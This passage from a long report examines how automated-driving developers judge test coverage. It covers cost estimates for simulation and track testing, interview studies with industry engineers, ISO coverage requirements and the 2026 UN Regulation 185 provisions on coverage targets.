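Hardware rigs benefit less from scale. A rig runs the vehicle's real control unit in real time, so 200,000 tests of 30 seconds each would occupy one rig for 69 days. Ten rigs would finish in a week, but unlike with cloud computers, the manufacturer has to buy and maintain them and needs a different set for each control unit.

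Track tests take people as well as equipment. In the UK's HumanDrive project, HORIBA MIRA mostly used robotic dummies that a car can hit without danger. Its team concluded that engineers must program a concrete scenario before the track run can start, however the customer describes the test, according to Electronic Specifier's *HumanDrive scenario-based testing spurs standardisation*. Hillman says that each scenario takes longer and costs more on a proving ground than in simulation, and notes that companies monitoring cars in service have to be selective about which data they store.

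People must also review the failures that testing reports. Cui and colleagues recommend that test reports list duplicates, implausible scenarios and simulator artefacts alongside genuine failures, and most of the alarms in their pool were not failures of the driving system. A report that gives only the number of failures leaves out most of this work. Academic comparisons often omit other labour too. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) observes that search methods based on repeated simulation rely on simulation being inexpensive and ignore the cost of creating test cases.

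A rough calculation for the motorway pilot shows how these parts compare. It uses 200 logical scenarios, each with 1,000 simulated tests of 30 seconds and 50 recorded examples. Each example costs €240, which is Glasmacher and colleagues' estimate for roadside data. The track testing consists of 300 runs at the pace of Fremont and colleagues' crew of eight, plus the same amount of time for setup. The other inputs are assumptions: a machine-hour costs €2, an hour of an engineer's time costs €100, and a logical scenario takes 40 hours to model and four to update for each version. One simulated test in a hundred is also assumed to raise an alarm, which takes 15 minutes to sort.

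| Item | First version | Each later version |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling 10,000 recorded scenarios | €2,400,000 | – |
| Modelling and updating scenarios | €800,000 | €80,000 |
| Simulation, 1,667 machine-hours | €3,300 | €3,300 |
| Sorting 2,000 alarms | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Track runs, without site rental | €77,000 | €77,000 |
| Total | about €3.3 million | about €210,000 |

The totals are far below McKinsey's because they leave out the tools, test cars, data storage, hardware rigs and most of the staff, so only the proportions are of interest. Simulation makes up less than 2% of the cost of a later version. That share would rise to only about 14% if a machine-hour cost €20, which could happen when the simulator has to render camera and LiDAR data.

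Running more tests does not much change the balance between computing and sorting costs, because the number of alarms grows with the number of tests. One simulated test costs less than two cents in computing. At one alarm per hundred tests, sorting the alarms costs an average of 25 cents per test. Twenty million variants, in line with Foretellix's count, would need about €330,000 of computing and produce 200,000 alarms, which some 30 people would need a year to sort, at a cost of €5 million. Computing costs more than sorting only when fewer than one test in about 1,500 raises an alarm. A mature system may reach that rate if the simulator produces few artefacts.

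By comparison, driving 6.14 billion kilometres at an assumed €1 per kilometre would cost €6.14 billion for every version. On these numbers, coverage-based testing is tens of thousands of times cheaper, but unlike the drive, it would not measure the rate of fatal accidents.

Vehicle variants multiply the work again, because a new camera position, a heavier body or different brakes can change how the same software behaves. With five variants and ten releases a year, testing would cost about €7.3 million a year if the scenarios were updated once per release and everything else were repeated for each variant. Simulation would account for around €170,000 of that. The manufacturer could save most by showing that some variants behave alike and need no separate track runs. For simulated tests, engineers could compare maps such as GUARD's across variants and examine the differences first.

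Labelling falls between the two kinds of cost. A manufacturer pays for it once and can reuse the labels for every version, until it extends the ODD to a new country or to winter driving and needs new recordings. Sorting is the cost that software could reduce most. If a tool grouped the 2,000 alarms into 100 distinct problems, an engineer would need 25 hours instead of 500. But when Cui and colleagues checked their own labels, the disagreements were mainly about duplicates, and a tool that wrongly merges alarms from two different problems will hide one of them from the people deciding on the release.

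## What engineers say in interviews and surveys

Companies rarely publish how their teams decide they have tested enough, so researchers have asked the engineers. The studies are small, and the interviewees mostly spoke in general terms because their employers keep test results confidential. Their answers still show where engineers use coverage figures in release work and where they find them of little help.

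### Studies from 2018 to 2023

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018), in *The Science of Testing*, interviewed 18 experts from different countries and from across the industry's supply chain, each with more than ten years' experience. The experts said the main challenges with test methods were defining pass/fail criteria and writing complete and consistent requirements. Missing pass/fail criteria affect what a coverage figure means. If nobody has agreed how hard the motorway pilot may brake after a cut-in, a test can count towards coverage without showing whether the system passed. The experts thought a good scenario should test a safety goal and the ways the system may fail, so Khastgir and colleagues proposed adding hazard-based tests to the traditional requirements-based ones.

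*Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lou, Deng and colleagues, 2022) combined interviews at ten companies with a survey that received 100 complete answers from 1,978 questionnaires. More than half of the respondents worked at research institutes and only seven at traditional vehicle manufacturers, so the survey describes developers in general better than it describes release teams.

Eighty per cent of respondents drew their test scenarios from common driving scenes, 40% from traffic law and 23% from accident reports. For real-world tests, the measures they named most often were performance in unfamiliar scenes (78%), passenger experience (63%), robustness (53%) and latency (49%); coverage was not among them. When Lou and colleagues asked about four needs, 68% rated better tools for labelling data as important or very important, and 63% gave the same ratings to finding unexpected situations.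 One interviewee gave the example of lane lines on Californian highways that became hard to distinguish at sunset, a situation the company had not included in its scenario tests.

Another interviewee said an ADS needs 50,000 to 100,000 kilometres of road testing. Even the larger figure is far less than the 1.6 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to support a claim about reported crashes.

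For *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles*, Beringhoff, Greenyer and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 experts on Level 4 systems, ten from industry and three from research institutes. One expert wanted the industry to formalise when a team has tested enough. Another thought the biggest challenge was converting tested scenarios into mileage, the unit used in accident statistics. The researchers found no publication on how to do this.

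Engineers can in principle convert a number of scenario tests into an equivalent driving distance if they know how often the scenario occurs in traffic. For illustration, if a car on a motorway met a cut-in every 50 kilometres, a thousand cut-ins drawn at random from real traffic would represent 50,000 kilometres of driving, but only for cut-ins. The tests would provide no evidence about debris on the road. A test set chosen for coverage contains many unusual combinations, so it would need reweighting before the conversion.

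Eleven of the 13 experts said that an automated vehicle may avoid the situation engineers want to test, and that a test driver cannot steer it closer because the software is in control. If the motorway pilot always drops back early, the box for very short gaps at high speed stays empty. A coverage report would show a missing test, although the cause may be good driving. Engineers would have to separate the situations they have not tried from those the vehicle will not enter, much as programmers separate untested code from unreachable code.

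Beringhoff conducted, transcribed and coded all the interviews alone, so the count of 31 challenges depends on how one person sorted the answers. But a 2017 study by Knauss and others, with 26 participants, had already identified four of the same challenges, including the complexity of scenarios and the simulation of sensors.

Song, Engström and Runeson (2023), in *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios*, interviewed 13 people at seven companies in Sweden between May and November 2022. Engineers there still chose most test scenarios by hand. Two interviewees from one company said the choice depends on the stage of development. Early on, simple and common scenarios are enough because the system fails even those. Later, engineers test newly developed functions, and they use rare and dangerous scenarios only once the system is mature. Two others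 wanted a catalogue of known scenarios to run on every software release, because a team that tests only critical scenarios would miss many ordinary problems.

The interviewees disagreed about whether a list can ever be complete. One thought that expert knowledge might be enough for a system confined to a small area, with a safe fallback for anything unforeseen. Another considered this highly unlikely even in a limited ODD, and pointed to accidents caused by falling objects such as loose wheels. The first interviewee also argued against focusing too much on finding every critical scenario. Citing a Tesla that had failed to classify a horse-drawn carriage, this interviewee thought it reasonable to leave carriages off the test list as long as the car slowed down or pulled over when it met something it did not recognise. Such a fallback makes an incomplete list less dangerous, but engineers then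 have to test whether the car recognises when to use it.

The three researchers analysed the same interviews again in *An Empirically Grounded Path Forward for Scenario-based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024). They also found that companies used different concepts and methods and lacked comprehensive standards and effective tools.

### How nine companies decide

Song also led the most recent interview study with several companies, *In the Driver's Seat*. The researchers spoke to one person at each of nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium. Five of the companies make vehicles. The interviewees, who included testers, engineers and managers, had two to 12 years' experience of automated driving.

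None of the engineers described a coverage figure that decides a release by itself. Two used coverage and performance measures to decide whether a particular test activity needed more tests. One, an engineering manager in Belgium, compared the results with requirements set before the campaign began. Two relied partly on experience when it was unclear whether they had tested enough, and two said time and resources also affected how much testing they did.

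For the whole system, interviewees mentioned collision avoidance, success rates, scenario coverage, regulation and certification results. Mileage remained important. A senior engineer at a British technology company described releasing a system in phases, each with a mileage target. That engineer and a system analyst in Sweden also looked at whether the vehicle's behaviour stayed consistent as mileage increased. Using mileage in this way can reveal frequent problems that nobody put on the scenario list, but it provides little evidence about rare ones.

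The head of a small Japanese company treated certification scenarios as the minimum and human crash statistics as a higher benchmark. The Swedish analyst used Goal Structuring Notation, which lays out a safety case as a tree of claims and evidence. The notation helps engineers see which test supports which claim, but the analyst still found it hard to define the top claim, "safe enough".

Interviewees described ways to extend a scenario collection, such as adding road recordings or using AI to generate new combinations. They reported no established method for judging whether the collection covers enough or whether its scenarios are realistic enough. The study does not give a coverage percentage that any of the companies requires.

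This evidence is limited. Seven of the nine participants were contacts of the researchers or came from earlier collaborations. Even if the researchers had picked nine companies at random, finding no established method at any of them would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 28% of companies having one. No American robotaxi operator took part, and the researchers relied on participants' accounts without inspecting test records. Participants could correct their transcripts, which guards against misquotation but not against flattering accounts of their employers' processes.

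### Twelve questions from one carmaker

*From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) starts from 12 questions about testing, proposed by four engineers at a partner company. The researchers describe the partner only as a long-established automotive company, but it is presumably Volvo Cars, where two of the four researchers work. Five people, only one of whom had helped to write the questions, scored them for importance and urgency on a five-point scale.

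| Question, shortened | Mean score |
|---|---|
| How does the architecture, end-to-end or modular, affect the test strategy? | 4.40 |
| How can we argue that testing of an end-to-end system is complete? | 4.40 |
| How do we validate simulation and manage its gap to reality? | 4.20 |
| How do we adapt conventional methods, such as unit tests, to end-to-end systems? | 4.00 |
| How can we reuse safety evidence across rapid software updates? | 3.80 |
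| How do we test the quality of data? | 3.60 |
| How can we argue that testing of an ADS is complete? | 3.40 |
| How do we define scenario-based testing systematically? | 3.40 |
| How do we handle an infinite number of possible scenarios? | 3.20 |
| What coverage metrics can we use? | 3.20 |
| How do we ensure enough coverage of the ODD and of rare events? | 2.80 |
| Which coverage figures define "enough testing" in traffic with several road users? | 2.80 |

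The six questions about completeness in general have the six lowest scores. If one of the five raters changes a score by one point, the mean moves by 0.2, so the order of questions with similar scores means little. The gap between 3.40 and 4.40 is more substantial because it averages a full point per rater.

These engineers may have thought completeness important despite the low scores, since one of the two top questions is also about completeness, but for end-to-end systems, in which one learned model maps sensor data to driving. The paper gives no reasons for the scores. The raters may have found their company's present answers for modular systems acceptable, or doubted that anyone would answer the general questions soon.

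### One relevant paper out of 159

The researchers then searched four databases for papers that addressed the two top questions. On completeness, they found 159 different papers and judged one relevant. Other useful papers on coverage may exist, because the researchers excluded studies that did not explicitly deal with end-to-end driving systems, and that rule would exclude much of the general work on scenario coverage. The paper they kept may be a loose match, since its title uses "end-to-end" to describe the testing solution rather than the driving system.

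Pathrudkar and others present SAFR-AV, a method that builds tests from recorded driving. Engineers first define a behavioural competency, something the vehicle must be able to do, such as changing lane. SAFR-AV then retrieves real scenarios in which the competency matters, learns how their parameters vary together, and generates plausible variations.

The learning step matters because traffic parameters depend on one another. Drivers often cut in with a gap of five metres in a slow queue but seldom at 130 km/h. A tool that draws speed and gap independently produces too many combinations that rarely occur. A joint distribution keeps the two linked, so the tests cover more of what happens on the road for the same effort. However, it also leaves out any situations missing from the recordings.

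The company's engineers considered SAFR-AV highly relevant because they were already working on coverage-driven tests based on real data. They also knew the difficulties. Complex scenarios have many parameters, and a statistical model has to capture how all of them are related, including relations that are not linear. Song, Nouri and colleagues list four questions that remain open:

- How should a company define its coverage targets?
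- What level of coverage can it realistically achieve?
- How can it measure coverage in a meaningful way?
- How do coverage measures relate to completeness and safety?

The answers depend on each other, because a company cannot justify a 95% coverage target over a 90% one until it knows how much risk the extra five percentage points remove. The engineers identified through their work the same gaps that Zhao and colleagues describe from statistical theory.

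### Sixteen ways to find a crash

On the question of architecture, the search found 1,230 different papers, and the researchers selected 16. All 16 generate critical scenarios. The researchers summarised each in a sentence and presented it at a workshop, which brought the number of practitioners in the whole project to 21. Grouped by the engineers' main reaction, the papers divide like this:

| Main reaction | Papers | What the methods do |
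|---|---|---|
| Useful, or close to current work | 7 | Compare two software versions; search the most influential parameters first; compute the hardest situation a car can still handle; generate realistic traffic at a chosen level of risk; train several cars to create conflicts; alter lane images; put misleading patterns on pedestrians' clothes |
| Similar technique already in use | 1 | Estimate the probability of rare failures in steps |
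| Promising, but complex or beyond current tools | 3 | Mutate scenarios to provoke traffic violations; turn dangerous traffic into camera images; generate video from several cameras |
| Doubtful realism | 3 | Change the surroundings until the car breaks a requirement (two papers); alter the pixels of video frames |
| Possibly useful later | 2 | Make several automated cars block each other; train a pedestrian to cause collisions |

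The engineers liked the method that computes the hardest manageable situation because differences between systems are clearest near the limit. For example, a car travelling at 130 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 81 metres to stop, ignoring reaction time. If a stationary obstacle is 200 metres away, almost any system will pass, and at 50 metres no system can stop in time. A test with the obstacle slightly beyond the braking distance shows how quickly the system recognises it and how well it brakes.

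The company already uses subset simulation, which breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common events. Suppose one in a million cut-ins ends in a crash. Engineers first find the riskiest tenth of ordinary cut-ins, then generate variations of those and find the riskiest tenth again. Six such steps reach a probability of one in a million with perhaps 6,000 simulations, whereas random testing would need about 100 million to see 100 crashes. The engineers were concerned that scenarios have too many dimensions for such methods.

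Engineers found the study of pedestrians' clothing highly relevant because they had seen the problem themselves. Clothing colours could make the perception software miss a pedestrian partly or entirely, for instance by blending into the background. A scenario list that specifies each pedestrian's position and speed but not their clothing would not cover this failure, however finely the engineers divided the other parameters.

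Engineers were more sceptical of methods that search for violations of any requirement, such as a speed limit, because the resulting scenarios were hard to interpret and might be implausible. They also wondered whether a camera would ever record the altered pixels used in one study.

The engineers reacted to summaries without trying the methods on their own software, and different engineers commented on different papers. Their comments are therefore better evidence of what would stop a company from adopting a method than of which method works best. The engineers asked for a common framework for comparing the methods. None of the 16 papers answers the question about completeness either.

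### What end-to-end systems change

All ten people interviewed by Lou and colleagues for a 2022 study worked on modular systems, and they thought that end-to-end models handled complicated situations poorly. Lou and colleagues criticised researchers for designing most of their test methods for end-to-end models, which industry seldom used. By 2026, however, engineers at one large carmaker gave their highest scores to questions about end-to-end models.

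A modular system lets a team split the argument for completeness into parts. The team can test perception on labelled recordings to measure how reliably it detects pedestrians in each kind of weather and light. It can test the planner separately in simulation, using lists of objects and their positions. It then has to argue that the planner tolerates any error perception is likely to make.

Suppose the team wants to cover 1,000 viewing conditions and 1,000 traffic situations. Testing them separately takes 2,000 tests. But an end-to-end system makes decisions without first producing a list of objects from its sensor data, so the team cannot assume that a system that handles a traffic situation in sunshine will also handle it in fog. Testing every combination takes a million tests. A computing cluster could run them, but each would need simulated camera images, and errors in those images would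 affect the results.

The divided argument always had gaps, as the missed obstacles in the model-car experiments showed, but it let engineers identify which part to repair and which tests to repeat. Retraining an end-to-end model to fix one behaviour can change any other, which is probably why the raters also gave high scores to adapting unit tests and reusing evidence after updates.

Interviewees in the nine-company study reported the same shift. A chief engineer at a Chinese vehicle maker said that object-level models can often represent traditional rule-based systems, whereas newer learned systems need large amounts of data from several sensors. That engineer and a researcher at a Swedish manufacturer found established safety arguments harder to apply to learned systems, particularly when justifying the choice of scenarios, the coverage of the environment and the accuracy of the simulation.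 Another participant said that learned world models could help by combining simulation, training and testing more closely.

### Obstacles old and new

Most of what engineers complained about in 2026 was familiar.

| Obstacle | Studies from 2018 to 2023 | Studies from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined targets | Unclear pass/fail criteria; no rule for when to stop | No established way to judge coverage; no agreed meaning of "safe enough" |
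| Too many parameters | A nearly endless space of scenarios | Many dimensions even in simple scenarios |
| Unrealistic scenarios | Search results that may never occur in traffic | The same, and doubts about generated images |
| Methods that do not fit company tools | Laborious scenario code; difficult integration | Pipelines with many stages; recordings that engineers cannot easily alter |
| Failures that do not recur | Possible unpredictability of the vehicle | Occasional critical failures with no general remedy |
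| Limited time and budget | Costly data and road tests | Schedules that restrict coverage |
| Evidence split between companies | Different duties for suppliers and manufacturers | Diagnosis that depends on suppliers |
| Completeness of end-to-end systems | Not a main concern | Joint highest score at one carmaker |

Of the problems engineers report, the lack of defined targets has lasted longest. Experts in 2018 could not always say what counted as passing a test, and engineers in 2026 could not say how many passes were enough. A company could solve the first problem by setting clear limits for every test and still make no progress on the second.

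Interviewees in Sweden told Song, Engström and Runeson that descriptions of the operational design domain (ODD) were often too vague for choosing parameters. For example, they did not define how to quantify rain or what counts as a dry road. Two interviewees added that an ODD does not include component failures, so tests derived from it omit those failures. A scenario list could therefore cover the whole written ODD without including a blocked camera.

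Interviewees disagreed about why some generated scenarios were unrealistic. Some said search algorithms produced scenarios that would hardly ever happen, and wanted to build real-world probabilities into the search. Two others blamed engineers for setting the search limits badly, for example by allowing impossible relative speeds. Another warned against discarding scenarios just because no one had seen them yet, since electric scooters were once new to traffic too. Engineers who set a coverage target have to decide which unlikely scenarios to keep, because each one adds to the total that coverage is measured against.

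The tool problem also predates end-to-end systems. In the 2022 survey, 65% of respondents found it cumbersome to build test cases with the toolkits of existing simulators, and Lou and colleagues counted 258 lines of code for a simple lane-cutting scenario in the OpenSCENARIO format. Experts interviewed by Beringhoff and colleagues said that different simulators could interpret the same scenario file differently, so two teams might report coverage of the same scenario after running different tests. *Test Case Specification Techniques and System Testing Tools in the Automotive Industry* (2025), a literature review supplemented by industry experience, describes fragmented tools tied to older systems and practice that often depends on individual expertise. At the carmaker in the 2026 study, many scenarios were still recordings that engineers could not fully search or modify. They would have to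 change this before they could use a method that generates thousands of variations.

A system tester at a Chinese manufacturer described critical failures that appeared only occasionally and were hard to reproduce under identical conditions. Such failures are a bigger problem for coverage than the interviews make explicit. If a vehicle fails a scenario in one run out of 20 on average, a single run has a 95% chance of passing, and the report will show the scenario as covered. The team would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure. Repeating every scenario 59 times would use up the saving from a well-chosen test set. A team could instead repeat only the scenarios with narrow margins, but it might miss abrupt failures elsewhere.

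The totals for a development programme do not show all the ways that time and money limit testing. Two of the nine interviewees said that shortages of time or equipment could restrict coverage or force a team to accept known limitations. *State of Test Optimization for Variability in Industry* (Abbas, Saadatmand and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar constraint outside automated driving, from a survey of one representative at each of seven companies, two of them automotive. When time was short, one of the automotive companies might test its navigation system on only a subset of the map data. This is reasonable if someone records what the team left out, but a coverage percentage reflects the omission only if the omitted data stay in the denominator.

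The division of work between companies also affects coverage figures. A specialist at a Swedish vehicle maker told Song, Engström and Runeson that suppliers of driving functions have limited responsibilities and may concentrate on finding and fixing problem scenarios, whereas the vehicle manufacturer must ensure that the car is safe throughout its ODD. A supplier can therefore finish with a long list of repaired failures and no measure of coverage. If a failure occurs only occasionally in the finished vehicle, the manufacturer's testers may need the supplier's help to find the cause. An engineer at a German testing service said the team first had to fit vehicles with cameras and special equipment to read their internal signals. Nobody in the published interviews described how a manufacturer combines a supplier's coverage figures with its own.

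## What standards and regulators ask for before release

Standards and regulations for automated vehicles increasingly call for coverage, but nearly all of them let the manufacturer choose the figure. Engineers who need a rule for when to stop testing will therefore rarely find one there. Under a UN regulation that should take effect in January 2027, assessors will have to check coverage before they approve an ADS.

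### Coverage in the ISO standards

ISO 26262 is the most specific about coverage because it deals with code, and a tool can measure how much of the code the tests execute. Its software part rates how strongly it recommends three structural coverage criteria for unit tests at each Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL).

| Criterion | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | highly recommended | highly recommended | recommended | recommended |
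| Branch coverage | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| MC/DC | recommended | recommended | recommended | highly recommended |

Once engineers combine the units, they should also measure which functions and function calls the tests have run, especially at ASIL C and D. The standard sets no percentage for any of these measures. A team that finds its coverage insufficient has to add tests or justify the shortfall, for example by showing that no input can reach a branch.

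Under ISO 21448, developers have no complete list of scenarios to count, so they must choose and justify an acceptance criterion and a validation target. The acceptance criterion is the level of risk they consider tolerable. The validation target is the evidence that would show the vehicle meets that criterion, such as a number of failure-free kilometres.

Suppose the maker of the motorway pilot accepts at most one injury crash at a cut-in per 10 million kilometres. At 95% confidence, the formula behind the mileage argument gives a validation target of 30 million kilometres without such a crash. If a car meets a cut-in every 50 kilometres, testing it on 600,000 cut-ins drawn at random from real traffic would be equivalent. This is a usable rule for when to stop testing, but it measures risk rather than coverage.

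Few developers could test on that scale before every release. Under clause 11 of the standard, they must also validate the vehicle in unknown scenarios, for example through simulation and randomised tests. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) notes that limited resources force developers to concentrate on the most useful tests, and that an ODD description may not capture every possible scenario.

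*When and How Severely* (2026) shows how much of the work falls to the developer. It proposes an acceptance criterion under clause 6.5 for models that turn camera images and language into driving actions. For each scenario, the criterion combines the amount of disturbance at which the model exceeds a 15% error budget with the rate of severe outcomes. Stop signals and overtaking have the same disturbance threshold, but outcomes at stop signals are more severe, so a single number per scenario would hide the difference. The 15% budget was the researchers' own choice, and another team could justify 10% or 20%.

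Two newer standards cover scenario sets. *SevDiff* (2026) describes ISO 34502 as a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation. Engineers who follow it concentrate on dangerous scenarios that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. This shortens the list, but they have to judge what is foreseeable. ISO 34505, published in 2025, covers how to evaluate scenarios and generate test cases. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, engineers measure coverage against the system's requirements, its ODD and the test criteria, then rank the scenarios and turn the most important into repeatable tests.

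After testing, engineers using ISO 34505 also compare the tests they specified with the tests that ran, check whether the simulation was valid, and assess exposure. These checks address weaknesses that researchers found in plain coverage figures, such as the difference between requested and realised coverage in the WM-Cov study. ISO 34505 improves what goes into a coverage figure, but the developer still decides when the figure is high enough.

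### A regulation and its twin

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's (UNECE) World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) approved the first global rules for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). It approved two texts with closely matching requirements because countries cooperate on vehicle rules under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (the GTR) falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, where manufacturers self-certify.

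R185 should take effect around 30 January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. A member can still choose not to apply it from the date it takes effect. The GTR affects manufacturers only through national rules. Each country that has joined the 1998 agreement is expected to start writing all or part of the GTR into its rules, or to explain in writing why it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

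Under both texts, the manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, credible tests, a safety case and a plan for monitoring its vehicles in service. The ADS must be free of unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session report reproduced in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). According to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), on the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech, a type-approval authority reviews the safety case under R185 and a designated assessor reviews it under the GTR.

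### The coverage provisions

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* lists and quotes the provisions on coverage. The table below uses R185's paragraph numbers. Matching sections in the GTR are numbered two lower, so paragraph 7.3.1.3 of R185 is 5.3.1.3 in the GTR, as WMG's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) shows. The two sets of numbers are easy to confuse, and Foretellix cites the first provision by its GTR number. In November the drafting group proposed correcting references in the GTR that still used R185's numbers.

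| Paragraph | Who acts | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3.2.13 | Manufacturer | Describe how it identifies and generates nominal, critical and failure situations from data, expert knowledge and random methods |
| 7.3.2.14 | Manufacturer | Explain how it selects scenarios to cover foreseeable conditions, including those that need a fallback, and how it explores their parameters |
| 7.3.2.16(a) | Manufacturer | Give the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind its claim of reasonable ODD coverage |
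| 8.3.1.4(g) | Assessor | Check that the tests reasonably cover foreseeable conditions and events, including those at and beyond the ODD boundary |
| 8.3.2.1.2 | Assessor | Check that virtual, track and real-world tests together cover enough to support the safety case |
| 8.3.2.4.1.5 | Assessor | Judge whether the set of tests is suitable in coverage, consistency and relevance |

For the motorway pilot, a nominal situation might be a car cutting in with plenty of room. A critical situation might be a car cutting in with a short gap and braking, and a failure situation might be the radar failing during the cut-in. So a manufacturer has to test component failures even though an ODD does not list them.

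Testing also has to cover the edges of the ODD. If the motorway pilot is designed for rain of up to 5 millimetres per hour, engineers need to test cut-ins just below and just above that limit, as well as at 2 millimetres, to see whether the system recognises when it has to hand over or stop. The experiments that compared coverage methods concentrated on ordinary traffic conflicts, so there is little evidence on which method works best at these edges.

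Annex 7 defines coverage by how well the scenarios represent the driving situations needed to validate the requirements. A manufacturer can measure it on the scenarios used in the tests and on the behaviour and performance the ADS demonstrates in them. The two figures differ if, for example, a motorway ADS drops back early in a planned short-gap test. The test still counts towards scenario coverage, but the vehicle has not demonstrated an emergency response.

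Many academic criteria would fit these provisions. A manufacturer could count pairs of parameter values, the traffic patterns that Mühlenstädt and Bause search for, or the share of the parameter space that GUARD can label as pass or fail. Each has a method and a metric, and the manufacturer can add a target. But these criteria would give different percentages for the same tests, so an assessor can't compare two manufacturers by their figures alone. The assessor has to judge whether the criterion suits the ODD and whether the target is high enough.

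The requirement for combined coverage needs similar care. Suppose a manufacturer divides its cut-ins into 100 boxes, covers 80 in simulation, and can run track tests in only 20. If it tests the 20 boxes that simulation missed, combined coverage reaches 100%, but no box has both a simulated and a physical result, so nobody can check the simulator against the track. If it instead tests 20 of the simulated boxes on the track, it gets 20 comparisons, but combined coverage stays at 80%. An assessor who looked only at combined coverage would prefer the first plan, although most of its evidence comes from an unchecked simulator. A sensible plan would include some track tests in boxes that simulation covered and some in boxes it missed.

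### How assessors judge a simulator

Manufacturers must show that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets type-approval rules for driverless vehicles, already includes a similar check. Assessors examine what the simulation can model, how closely it matches reality, whether its code and data are correct, what training its users need, and whether it suits the automated driving system and its operational design domain.

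The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the United States, objects that the GTR's version is too prescriptive. Some of the requirements cover the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulation tools. The alliance wants assessors to focus instead on whether the results are reliable.

That argument has merit, because a well-documented tool with qualified staff could still have a high share of false passes. But reviewing the process can catch errors that a few track comparisons miss. For example, an assessor who read the calibration records of the small car in *Mind the Gap!* might have spotted the error in its simulated left turns without driving the car.

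Neither kind of review shows how many tests that pass in simulation would fail on the track, so the manufacturer would still have to repeat a random sample of them there.

### Miles as evidence

Real-world tests count as evidence under the new regulation, so Foretellix goes too far when it claims that "miles driven is not evidence" whereas scenario coverage with a documented method is. One of the provisions it quotes requires the assessor to consider real-world tests alongside virtual and track tests, and UNECE's *ADS: Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) also lists real-world testing as a required part of validation. Foretellix sells software that measures scenario coverage, so it benefits if customers conclude that road mileage no longer counts.

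A manufacturer that reported only a total distance would not have explained which conditions its vehicles met or why those conditions reasonably cover the operational design domain (ODD). Suppose its test cars drove 100,000 kilometres and met 2,000 cut-ins. Engineers can sort the cut-ins into 100 combinations of speed, gap and weather, and find that the cars met 60 of them. They can also use the recordings to estimate how often each combination occurs and to look for situations that nobody had listed. Simulation can't do either without data from real traffic.

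Miles driven after release also count as evidence, since both rules require manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service and report on them. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on indicators that could warn of danger before a crash, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making. The researchers tested the indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large US driving study. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

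Such indicators could give a regulator useful information long before a fleet has driven enough miles to produce reliable crash statistics. They would be less useful for detecting failures like Waymo's, in which cars drove past stopped school buses or into closed lanes without coming close to a collision.

### A target without a value

R185 requires the manufacturer to set a coverage target and meet it, but does not fix the value. GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, has prepared guidance to help manufacturers and assessors interpret the rules. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) presents the regulatory text in tables alongside explanations and examples. According to UNECE's *ADS: Draft guidance and interpretation document* (2026), a draft from May, the guidance introduces no new obligations. It therefore cannot impose a minimum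 target.

Proposals made during the drafting suggest how assessors may approach the question. The European Commission's *ADS guidance and interpretation: Proposal to explain para. 7.3.2.14* (2026) encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and justify the overall number, since the variety needed depends on the use and the ODD. The proposal removed references to user numbers and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. Another Commission paper, *ADS guidance and interpretation: Proposal to explain para. 8.3.2.4.1.4* (2026), encourages calculations, but for the number of test participants.

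The Commission may have moved the statistics to the paragraph about people because they fit better there. But if the final guidance follows this division, a manufacturer could have to justify 40 test participants with a calculation and 100,000 scenarios with a written argument. GRVA submitted a further version of the guidance on 13 November for the WP.29 session later that month.

The best reason for leaving the coverage target open is that the rules apply to very different vehicles. R185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A slow shuttle on a fixed route and a robotaxi in a large city need different scenario lists, so the same percentage would mean different things for each.

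A fixed percentage would also be easy to reach by drawing larger boxes. Suppose two manufacturers each run 300 random tests of a cut-in, spread evenly over the same ranges. The first divides the ranges into 100 boxes and the second into 400. On average, the first will reach

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{300}\approx 95\%$$

of its boxes, while the second will reach only 53%. A regulator that required 95% would approve the first set of tests and reject the second, although the tests are equally good. To make the percentage meaningful, it would also have to specify the boxes for every kind of vehicle and road.

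Regulators have managed to be precise when the task was narrow. UN Regulation No. 157, for automated lane-keeping on motorways, contains a formula for cut-ins. The system must avoid a collision with a slower car if the time to collision, when that car enters the lane, is greater than

$$\frac{v_{rel}}{2\times 6\ \text{m/s}^2}+0.35\ \text{s}$$

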